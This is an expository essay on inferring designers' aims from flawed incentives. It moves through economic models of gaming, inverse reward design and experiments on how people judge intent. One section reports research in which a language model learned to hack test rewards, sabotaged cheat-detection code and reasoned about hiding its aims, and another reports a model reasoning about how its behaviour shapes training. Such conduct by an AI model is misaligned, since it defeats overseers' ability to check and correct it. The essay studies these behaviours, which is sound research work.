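The example is a simple version of a point in a footnote to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). If employees can waste resources on manipulating a measure, the best incentives balance the real work they encourage against that waste. The paper is mainly about jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A school that pays teachers for test scores may get more drilling in basic skills and less attention to curiosity and creative thinking. This is a proxy failure if the school wanted both, but it isn't gaming, because drilling is real teaching.

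Their model gives the best rate of pay for the measured task. If we ignore the risk that bad luck lowers a teacher's score, the rate is

*B*₁ − *B*₂*d*,

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking, and *d* is how much effort on creative thinking the teacher drops for each extra unit spent on basic skills. With invented values of 1, 1.5 and 0.4, the best rate is 0.4. A school that sets this rate knows that it is losing some creative thinking, and it accepts the loss because the extra basic skills are worth more.

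Holmstrom and Milgrom show that paying a fixed sum can be better than offering a bonus. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and cares about finishing on time, which is easy to measure, and about courtesy and attention to detail, which aren't. They assume that the builder enjoys a certain amount of work and will divide it however the homeowner asks, as long as neither task pays more than the other. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder would focus only on finishing on time. A punctual job done with no care is worthless in the model, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum.

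Some employers seem to weaken incentives in this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food chains such as McDonald's took at most 10% of sales from franchisees, who run their own restaurants, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. A large sales bonus might encourage a hired manager to neglect the restaurant, because the manager, unlike a franchisee, wouldn't bear the resulting loss in its future value. The pattern fits the theory, though chains may have had other reasons for it.

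In a related model that the economist George Baker published in 1992, the measure is distorted because it responds most strongly to effort at the wrong times. Suppose that on half of all days a unit of effort at the call centre closes two calls worth 1 in total, and that on the other days, when the faults are harder, it closes one call worth 2. Ideally staff would put in 1 unit of effort on an easy day and 2 on a hard day. If *e* units of effort cost them *e*²/2, the best single rate per closed call is 0.8, and staff paid that rate put in 1.6 units on easy days and 0.8 on hard ones. The manager can see that staff work harder on the wrong days, but without a way to tell the days apart, changing the rate would only make things worse.

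### Reports that people can falsify

Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, consider someone with an uncertain income who wants to share the risk with a partner and can falsify the reported income at some cost. Tying the partner's payments more closely to reported income gives better protection, but it also increases the gain from a false report. A contract that removes every reason to lie may therefore have to give less protection. Lacker and Weinberg conclude that the best contract may involve some falsification, but they also identify conditions under which it involves none.

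In *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems*, Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995) describe an employer who could prevent falsification. But people with private information may demand a high price for revealing it honestly, and this can cost the employer more than the falsification does. Such an employer foresaw the failure, could have prevented it and knew how. All four of the onlookers' premises are therefore true, but their conclusion that the employer didn't care about honest reports is false.

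Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, apply this reasoning to company managers. In their model, a manager's effort raises the likely profit, but only the manager sees the true profit, so shareholders must rely on the manager's report. Flat pay would produce honest reports but no more effort than the manager's own shares encourage. A bonus based on reported profit encourages both effort and exaggeration. Crocker and Slemrod conclude that shareholders must tolerate some exaggeration unless the manager can afford to buy the whole company, in which case no bonus is necessary.

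They also work out a numerical case in which true profit lies between 0 and 1. Under the best contract, the manager doesn't exaggerate when true profit is 0 or 1. The exaggeration is greatest when true profit is about 0.37, and by their formula it is always less than 0.37. The shareholders aren't deceived, because reported profit always rises with true profit, so they can work out the true profit from the report. They lose only what the manager spends on inflating the report.

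The call centre is different because customers, who had no say in the pay scheme, lose out when staff hang up on them. A contract that is best for the employer and the worker may be terrible for customers, so a defence of the manager that relies on these models has to count their losses too.

### Kerr's explanation

Steven Kerr gave a less flattering account of such schemes in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). He thought that many employers reward the wrong behaviour because they are attached to simple numbers and focus on what is easy to see. In one case, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay claims accurately but judged their accuracy largely by customers' complaints and returned cheques. Customers usually objected only when they were paid too little, so staff had a good reason to overpay.

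Kerr's explanation for the insurer's behavior is that complaints were easy to count and the company went on counting them. This seems more plausible than the explanation that the company didn't check claims because checking every one would have cost more than the overpayments. Even if it would have, checking a small random sample would have been fairly cheap, and a company that had thought about the problem would probably have tried it. Kerr's explanation gives no reason to think the company wanted to overpay people.

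Kerr's employers and the economists' employers may run identical schemes, so to tell them apart we have to look at what they do when circumstances change. In the worked example, an employer who learns that gaming has become three times as easy should halve the rate, and one who learns that the cost of an audit has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2 should buy it. An employer acting from habit will probably do neither. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully too, which suggests that those firms, at least, had thought about what their workers might do.

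Kerr also allowed for hypocrisy. Some employers, he suspected, were getting exactly the behaviour they wanted while claiming to dislike it.

### How much gaming a sincere employer would tolerate

These models can be used to work out how much gaming is worth tolerating, so they can also provide evidence against an employer. Suppose that each unit of gaming is worth *v* to the employer, apart from the cost of paying for it. The value of *v* is negative for an employer who is upset that customers suffer, and positive for one whose head office is impressed by a high count. Profit is now *s* + *vs* − *s*², and the best rate is (1 + *v*)/2. The table compares three employers who value real effort equally.

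| Value of a unit of gaming to the employer | Best rate | Gaming | Most the employer would pay for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| +0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.01 |

Even the first employer, who cares about the customers, leaves some gaming in place if the audit is too expensive. But that employer would set a lower rate than the others and pay far more to eliminate gaming. If the audit costs 0.3, only the first employer buys it. If it costs 0.1, the second does too, so an employer who still refuses looks much more like the third.

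A high level of gaming has an innocent explanation if the employer didn't foresee it. An employer who believes the worker can't game the measure will set the rate at 1 and expect a profit of 0.5. The worker then produces 1 unit of gaming, twice as much as the second employer would tolerate, and the profit is zero. Once warned of this, a sincere employer should cut the rate or buy the audit. Continuing to pay a rate of 1 would make sense for an employer who valued a unit of gaming as highly as a unit of real work.

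A low level of gaming can also be misleading. An employer who values a unit of real effort at only 0.4, and gaming at nothing, does best by setting a rate of 0.2. This leads to only 0.2 units of gaming, less than in any row of the table. Employers who care little about the work have little reason to pay for it, so their staff have little to gain by cheating. This employer's low regard for the work shows in how little they would pay for an audit, at most 0.04. Refusing a cheap audit is therefore a sign that an employer either likes the gaming or hardly values the work.

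Nobody can look up how hard it is for a worker to game the count. An onlooker might estimate it by comparing how much the count and the real results rise when the rate of pay goes up, or might compare the employer with others in the same trade. These estimates are rough, and as the example with easier gaming showed, a mistake about the difficulty can change the tolerable level of gaming by half. Only gaming far above the estimated level should therefore carry much weight as evidence of the employer's aims.

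The length of time a failure lasts is also relevant. John and colleagues suggest that a proxy failure may persist because the pressures that would normally correct it are weak, or because someone higher up has found a use for it. Loyola and Portilla (2018), in *Misreporting, Optimal Incentives, and Auditing*, develop a model of the second kind, in which a company's board and its top managers tacitly collude against the shareholders. Like the shareholders in Crocker and Slemrod's model, this board permits managers to inflate earnings. The fact that a company permits inflated earnings therefore can't tell us which model is right. It would help to know whether the directors themselves profited from the inflated figures, and whether they tried to recover bonuses that managers had earned with them. Crocker and Slemrod reported in 2006 that companies could write such recovery clauses into contracts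 but almost never used them. (American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have recovery policies since 2023, so merely having one now says little about a board's sincerity.)

### Good and bad reasons for refusing a cheap remedy

The audit test assumes that an employer who dislikes gaming will always take a cheap way to stop it. Povel and Strobl (2019), in *Lying to Speak the Truth*, describe an exception. A manager may work hard and still get a bad interim result through bad luck. By manipulating that result, she corrects a misleading signal, and the company learns more about how hard she worked. In their model, the company could make manipulation harder at no cost to itself, yet it sometimes does better by allowing it.

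This excuse works only if the people who manipulate the measure are mostly the ones who deserve a better score. A call-centre manager could use it if good agents were closing a few calls early to make up for an unlucky week of hard faults, but not if agents were hanging up on callers to get more rest. He could probably tell which was happening from records of individual agents' calls.

Another good reason to refuse a remedy is that a partial one can make things worse. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) find that making a measure harder to game can increase gaming if scores determine prices, such as wages or the terms of a loan. When a credit score is harder to game, lenders trust it more and offer better terms for a higher one, so borrowers have more to gain from inflating it. This happens when gaming accounts for most of the variation in scores. It doesn't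 happen when people compete by rank for a fixed number of places, so a university with a set number of seats would not have a good reason to refuse to improve its entrance test on these grounds.

Employers also can't assume a remedy will work for them because it worked elsewhere. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) cites 2018 research on how employers can deter gaming by randomising the pay scheme, so that workers don't know which activities will count. In the paper's own model, where people manipulate their results to pass a set of tests, randomising the order of the tests never helps.

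An audit that detects gaming may not be enough to stop it. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) point out in *Contractibility Design* that to enforce a contract, an employer has to create evidence that can prove a breach. A supervisor may be sure that an agent hung up on a customer but be unable to prove that the line didn't fail. The cost of an audit should include the cost of obtaining that proof, which makes some refusals to audit more reasonable than they look.

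A designer has less excuse for refusing a remedy that consists of a few words. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which workers could gain by misreporting private information to the scheme's designer. Any scheme that reliably allowed the designer's preferred result also allowed the one that was best for the workers. When the experimenters labelled misreporting as a lie, workers told the truth more often and the designer earned more. The call-centre manager could try something similar by making staff confirm, before closing a call, that they had solved the customer's problem, and by telling them that a false confirmation is a lie. Some would lie anyway, so continued gaming would not show that he was insincere. But if he refused even to try the change, its cost would be a poor explanation.

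## Machines that infer their designer's aim from a flawed reward

In the economists' models, employers know what they want and only the onlooker has to guess. Some computer scientists have tried to build machines that infer what a designer wants. They mostly work with *reinforcement learning*, in which a designer writes a *reward function*, a rule for awarding points, and a program learns by trial and error to earn as many points as it can. The reward function is a proxy for what the designer wants, and programs often earn points without achieving it. In one boat-racing game, a program collected points by going round in circles and never won the race.

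Designers usually respond to a flawed reward function by correcting it and training the program again. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that the program should instead treat the reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. They called the problem of inferring the designer's true objective from the written reward function *inverse reward design*.

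### Alice and the lava

In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that works well there. Later the robot comes across lava, which she had not thought about. Her reward function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that only maximises that function may drive into the lava.

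A robot using inverse reward design starts with a range of objectives Alice might have. Lava is terrible under some of them and harmless under others. For each objective, the robot calculates how likely Alice would have been to write the reward function she wrote. It then applies Bayes' theorem to find which objectives are now most probable.

The calculation needs a model of how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the probability of a designer choosing a particular reward function is proportional to

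exp(*βV*),

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. *V* is how well the robot would do, by the designer's true objective, if it followed that reward function in the situations she had in mind. The number *β* measures how reliably she picks a good reward function. If *β* is 0 she picks at random, and the higher it is, the more likely she is to pick the best one.

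Alice considered only her training maps, which contained no lava. On those maps, a reward function that penalises lava leads to the same route as one that ignores it, so *V* is the same for both. Alice was therefore equally likely to leave lava out whether or not she hates it, and her omission gives the robot no reason to change its estimate of how much she minds lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. If someone says some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". But that conclusion depends on what the speaker knew. If they had looked at only half the apples, "some" would tell us little about the rest.

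A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava will still drive across it if the robot maximises the average of the plausible values and that average is about the value of dirt. The researchers therefore made the robot cautious by having it sample plausible objectives and choose a route that does well even under the worst of them.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, where the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable reward for it, the cautious robot touched lava in far fewer runs than one that took the reward literally.

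Another version simulated gaming of the reward. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but in the test, one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. Alice's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward relying on the other would have worked just as well on her maps. The cautious robot therefore did not rely on either sensor alone and preferred a target that both recognised.

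In the hardest versions, the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 noisy numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when the reward depended directly on those numbers. All the robots did much worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the program was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot's caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. No real engineers took part, and in the simpler versions the experimenters drew the reward function at random. Lavaland therefore shows what a robot can do if its model of the designer is right, but it doesn't test whether people choose rewards in that way. The researchers expected real designers to make more systematic mistakes than the model allows.

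### Asking the designer and repairing the reward

A designer's finished reward function mostly shows which behaviour she thought best, and little about how she would rank the others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice adjusts its reward function until it picks the $7 non-stop flight she wants. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one while she was watching, and the next ticket it buys is for an overnight flight.

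Their solution is to ask Alice questions. The program shows her two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she most wants, but by choosing the second she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. In simulations, as few as five small questions like this led to better decisions in new situations than the original method did. The program that answered for Alice followed the same formula for *β* and *V*, so these simulations don't test the formula either.

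Such a question also makes the designer foresee the flaw. We can't tell whether Alice minds overnight flights from her failure to mention them before the program asks, but once she has compared the two flights, we can draw conclusions from her choice. Someone who doubts whether the call-centre manager ever thought about repeat calls could similarly show him two pay schemes and how each would affect those calls.

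Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward works nearly as well as possible in the situations she had in mind. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop this assumption, which they think is often false. A designer who rewards self-driving cars for their average speed may have thought about traffic without foreseeing that the cars would block the slip roads onto a motorway to raise that average.

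The method trains a program on the flawed reward, has a person compare the program's behaviour with that of a safer program, and learns a correction to the reward. When the reward function ranks two behaviours wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse one instead of raising the score of the better one, because most known errors are rewards that are too high. On tests designed around reward gaming, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

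Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues thus rely less on what the original reward shows about its designer and more on her reaction to the results. This seems wise, because a bad result in a familiar situation may mean only that she lacked the foresight or skill to predict what her reward would encourage.

### When the designer had thought of lava

The same model can show how much foresight matters. Suppose the robot's shortest route crosses lava. Crossing lowers the designer's utility by 10 if she minds lava and by nothing if she doesn't. A detour lowers it by 1 either way. She can write a reward with a lava rule, which makes the robot take the detour, or leave the rule out, which makes it cross.

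| | Value to her if she omits the rule | Value to her if she includes it |
|---|---|---|
| She minds lava | −10 | −1 |
| She doesn't mind lava | 0 | −1 |

If she never considered lava, she would leave out the rule in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the omission is no evidence. (Natural selection, which considers nothing in advance, is always in this position.)

If she did consider it and minds lava, the probability that she omits the rule is

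exp(−10*β*) / [exp(−10*β*) + exp(−*β*)] = 1 / [1 + exp(9*β*)].

If she considered it and doesn't mind, the probability is

1 / [1 + exp(−*β*)].

For a careful designer, with *β* = 1, the probability of the omission is about 0.00012 if the designer minds lava and about 0.73 if the designer doesn't. The omission is therefore about 5,900 times as likely from a designer who doesn't mind lava. For a careless designer, with *β* = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.29 and 0.53, so the omission is only about 1.8 times as likely.

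Suppose 99 out of 100 designers mind lava. If a careful designer considered lava and left out the rule, the chance that she doesn't mind it rises from 1% to about 98%. If a careless designer did the same, the chance rises only to about 1.8%.

Now suppose that adding the rule costs 12, perhaps because the robot needs a new sensor. A designer who minds lava would lose 10 by omitting the rule and 13 by including it, so she too will usually omit it, with probability 1/[1 + exp(−3)], or about 0.95, when *β* = 1. A designer who doesn't mind lava omits the rule almost every time, so the ratio falls to about 1.05. The ratio is about 55 when the rule costs 5, and 2 when it costs 9, which is the amount it would save the designer who minds lava.

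| | Careful designer (*β* = 1) | Careless designer (*β* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered lava | 1 | 1 |
| Considered it, and the rule is free | 5,900 | 1.8 |
| Considered it, and the rule costs 12 | 1.05 | 1.4 |

When adding the rule takes more effort than it is worth, its omission is slightly better evidence that the designer doesn't mind lava if she is careless than if she is careful. A careful designer would leave the rule out even if she minded lava, but a careless designer who minded it would sometimes add the rule anyway.

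The ratio of 5,900 also holds only if we are certain that she considered lava. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she never thought of it, whichever kind of designer she is. A careful designer who minds lava then omits the rule with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00012, or about 0.1001, almost entirely because she might not have thought of lava. One who doesn't mind lava omits it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.76. The ratio drops to about 7.6. Even a 1% chance that she overlooked lava reduces it to about 72. In a dispute about a real designer, evidence that the warning reached them may therefore help more than a better estimate of how careful they usually are.

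People who mind lava are probably more likely to think of it, so overlooking it may be weak evidence of not minding it. That would raise the ratios a little.

As with the call-centre managers, the omission does little to distinguish malice from indifference. A careful designer who values a trip through the lava at +10 is only about 1.4 times as likely to omit the free rule as a careful designer who is indifferent to lava.

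### Telling values from mistakes

These calculations treat *β* as known, but *β* is difficult to separate from how much the designer cares. A careless designer with *β* = 0.1, who loses 10 in the lava and 1 on the detour, makes each choice with the same probability as a careful designer with *β* = 1 who cares a tenth as much, losing 1 in the lava and 0.1 on the detour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They model a person as a set of goals and a *planner*, which is whatever turns those goals into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes. They show that any goals can fit any behaviour if we choose the right planner, because we can always suppose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goals are.

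The call-centre manager, for instance, might have no goals. He might want only to do exactly what he does at every moment, and always succeed. Or he might want to avoid doing those things and fail every time. These explanations are absurd, but they fit his behaviour perfectly. Watching him for longer won't rule them out, because the proof holds even for an observer who already knows what he would do in every situation.

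Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually reject absurd ones, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. The absurd explanations are short because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes, so they expect it to be longer.

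They also argue that every realistic explanation has a reversed version that is about as simple. If the explanation is that Alice minds lava and usually chooses well, the reversed version is that she loves lava and usually chooses badly. The two are equivalent because reversing the sign of *β* and of every value in the formula doesn't change their product, so the probabilities stay the same. Inverse reward design avoids the problem by assuming that *β* is positive, meaning that designers tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and say that we can't derive them from observation alone.

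The argument against simplicity may also count against using it in physics. Physicists explain events through laws and starting conditions, and someone could always replace those laws with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The realistic explanation of a person might even be the shortest one, if goals and biases actually produce the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann support their claim that the absurd explanations are short better than their claim that the realistic one is longer. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, since a program that always picks the worst option need not be longer than one that always picks the best.

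In practice, onlookers can safely assume that managers aren't perfectly perverse. Ordinary mistakes are more troublesome, though preferring the simpler explanation helps somewhat. If a manager turns down ten cheap repairs, it is simpler to suppose that he gives solved calls little weight than that he made a different mistake each time. That advantage shrinks if one mistake would explain all ten refusals, as with the unread reports.

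### Expecting loopholes in general

AI researchers now largely expect reward functions to have loopholes. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 stories of surprising behaviour by AI systems from the work of more than 100 researchers. They conclude that such behaviour is common and that developers need to anticipate it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that human preferances are too complex to write down exactly. In their mathematical model, making an outcome-based objective safe for a sufficiently capable system would take an impractical amount of information.

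This is general foresight, like that of a designer who thinks that lava is one of a hundred hazards her robot might meet. If a careful designer thinks there is a 1% chance that lava lies on the robot's route, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05, even if adding the rule takes no effort. Adding a rule for every conceivable hazard would take a lot of effort. Leaving in such a loophole therefore shows very little about a developer's aims.

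Developers often learn about a particular loophole only when a program exploits it. Marklund and colleagues note that most past examples were harmless and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. A developer who sees a program exploit a loophole and then trains the next one on the same reward can foresee that specific problem and usually has an easier way to prevent it, so it is fair to ask why they left the loophole open.

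### Training a model on loopholes its designers knew about

In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, left such loopholes open on purpose to find out what else a language model learns when its training rewards cheating. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

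They first trained a model on invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick was to make a program exit before its tests could fail, with a signal that they had all passed. They then put the model through reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used in training and knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on some longer tasks it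 carried out by itself.

The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the tests for it did not include the instruction. The rewards were the same, so the instruction given during training caused the difference.

One interpretation is that the model learned something about its designers' wishes. Training without the instruction rewarded it for doing what they seemed not to want, and it became generally disobedient. The instruction made cheating a form of obedience, so rewarding it would not teach the model to disobey.

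MacDiarmid and colleagues favour an explanation based on association. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who cheat often do other bad things. Rewarding a model for cheating may therefore also make it more likely to do those things. An instruction that permits the cheating weakens the link, much as we can infer little from a bluff in poker about whether the player lies to friends. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent a designer with aims.

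Another experiment makes the simpler kind of explanation more plausible. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added an instruction during training that the model always speaks Spanish, and removed it afterwards, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. Speaking Spanish doesn't need permission, so the instruction seems to have worked because it already made the model answer in Spanish, leaving less for training to change. Permission to cheat could work in the same way, although it might also affect the model through what it implies about the designers.

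An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by varying who gives the model permission to cheat. If the model is learning about its designers' wishes, permission from Anthropic should reduce the bad behaviour more than the same words from someone with no say in the training. If permission matters only because it makes cheating less surprising, who gives it should make little difference, as long as the model cheats equally often in both cases.

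The results are also evidence against the idea that the model treated an open loophole as approval. If the model's training had worked like the onlookers' inference, an explicit statement that cheating was acceptable should have had little effect, but it had a large one. The comparison isn't decisive, because the model may have had no information about what the designers knew.

An onlooker who thought Anthropic wanted the model to cheat would have been right in this case. The researchers had taught it the tricks, so by Bratman's tests they intended the cheating and did not merely tolerate it. They wanted the model to cheat so they could study the consequences, but an onlooker could not have learned that purpose from the reward function alone.

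### Models that reason about what their developers want

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer provides more direct evidence. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report an example from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Transcripts of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally contained reasoning about how the model's present actions might affect later training. In some cases, this reasoning was about whether rewarding a bad action now would make similar actions more likely in future models. Nobody had prompted this, and the test scenarios didn't mention training.

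In the examples Højmark and Newman give, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting the goals it thought its developers wanted. This is closer to inverse reward design than anything in the Anthropic experiment, because the model's written reasoning refers to developers and their intentions. But it happened only occasionally, and a model's written reasoning may not determine its actions. Højmark and Newman also warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals from changing.

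Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward, including about the tests themselves. Predicting what earns reward is different from working out what a designer wants, and a model can do either badly. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that following every instruction is rewarded. If a flawed reward system did reward following every instruction, the model's prediction would be correct, but it would still be wrong if it inferred that its designers wanted this.

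## Experiments on how people judge a designer's motives

Psychologists have studied how people make this inference, mostly by giving them short stories about someone who knowingly lets something bad happen. These experiments show what people tend to conclude. Many of the best-known ones can't show whether people are right, because they have nothing to check the answers against, such as how likely the failure looked beforehand or what an employer really thought.

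### The chairman who did not care

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says he just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. In the second, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

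Of those who read the first story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. Knobe got similar results from 42 people who read about a lieutenant ordering soldiers up a hill without caring what happened to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, compared with 30% who said he moved them out of the line of fire intentionally when the order had that effect. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters a lot of blame (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and the helpful ones little praise (1.4).

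The chairman resembles the call-centre manager who gives solved calls no weight. By Bratman's tests, the chairman doesn't intend the harm, because he would do nothing to bring it about if it failed to occur. (Bratman allowed that people can do something intentionally without intending it.) The story describes the chairman as indifferent, so the answers don't show that people mistake indifference for a wish to do harm. They do show how people arguing about a designer can misunderstand each other. One onlooker says that the manager left the calls unsolved intentionally, meaning that he knew and went ahead anyway, and another takes this to mean that he wanted them unsolved.

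Later studies have replicated the result. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people, who rated on a seven-point scale how far he had acted intentionally. The averages were 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help, a slightly larger gap than Knobe's. Earlier studies had used whoever was available, but *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) put the question to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. There, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. The gap was larger among people in managerial jobs and smaller among first-generation immigrants.

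Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect among 416 Iranian students. But the study split the students among sixteen stories, with 26 reading each, so it is hard to tell whether the country, the stories or the small groups explain the different result.

In the German survey, 110 people said that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally. They still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 (none) to 6 (most severe). So people may blame a designer a good deal even if they think the designer did not intend harm.

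### Why harm seems more intentional than help

People are readier to blame someone for a bad side effect than to praise someone for a good one, and Knobe suggested that this makes them readier to call the bad one intentional. He later argued that morality is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. If he is right, people who call a designer's failure intentional are partly expressing disapproval, and we shouldn't treat their answer as a finding about the designer's motives.

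Most people who say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally seem to mean it. Some have suggested that people say this only because denying it would sound like an excuse. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements about the chairman. About 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and knowingly and deserved blame. Only 21% ranked first the statement that he harmed it knowingly but not intentionally and deserved blame, even though it would have let them condemn him without calling the harm intentional.

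In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) let people choose among several descriptions of what an agent had done. People rarely chose "intentionally" for a bad side effect and distinguished it from "knowingly". This may be consistent with the finding that people call harmful side effects intentional, since someone may find "knowingly" the better description and still think "intentionally" true. People may also interpret the question differently. In *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020) found that when the side effect is harmful, people take the question to be whether the agent intentionally acted, knowing that harm would follow, which the chairman clearly did. Anyone surveying opinion about a real designer would do better to ask separately whether the designer knew about the result, cared about it and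 wanted it.

Another explanation is that people are inferring the chairman's attitude sensibly. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, point out that following a norm reveals little about a person, because the norm already gives everyone a reason to follow it. Almost any chairman would accept a plan that raised profits and helped the environment. A chairman who accepts a plan that harms it shows that he values the extra profit more than what the plan will damage. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 in the helpful story and well above 1 in the harmful one.

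Uttich and Lombrozo varied the industry's standard while keeping the plan and the environmental damage it caused the same. The plan had a 25% chance of harming the environment. Some participants read that the standard allowed risks below 45%, and others that it allowed only risks below 5%. In a version with 431 participants, the average rating of whether the harm was caused "intentionally" was slightly higher when the plan broke the standard (4.96 out of 7) than when it met it (4.42).

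In another of their experiments, half of the 96 students judged someone who worked for a superhero, and the other half judged a supervillain's henchman whose job was to do as much evil as possible. Those who judged the superhero's worker showed the usual pattern, rating harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. Those who judged the henchman rated helpful side effects at least as intentional as harmful ones, although they still thought that helping was good and harming was bad.

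Later tests of this explanation have had mixed results. Papadopoulos, in *Testing the rational scientist model of the side-effect effect*, used psychiatric diagnoses to change which norms participants applied to a character and got results that the explanation did not predict. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019), in *What is the cognitive basis of the side‐effect effect?*, compared four explanations in six experiments, and the most successful was that people judge an attitude against a default. We expect a decent person to oppose harming the environment and to favour helping it, so indifference to harm looks like leaning towards it, and indifference to help looks like leaning away from it. Researchers also disagree about the role of emotion. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes the verdict on harm to emotion, while *Cold Side-Effect Effect* finds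 that emotion doesn't explain the influence of morality.

If people do judge against a default, their view of a designer depends on how much they think the designer ought to care. Customers who expect a call centre to put them first will see an indifferent manager as hostile. Head office, which expects him to watch his budget, may see nothing odd about him, even if it agrees with the customers about everything he knew and did.

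### Judging after the failure

Knobe's participants knew what the chairman foresaw because they read it in the story. Onlookers usually have to estimate what a real designer foresaw, and they do so after the failure. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked beforehand once we know it happened.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Participants read a description of a historical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that a different outcome had occurred, and participants rated the reported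 outcome as more likely whether or not the report was true. Because everyone had read the same description, this is an error and not just a difference of opinion.

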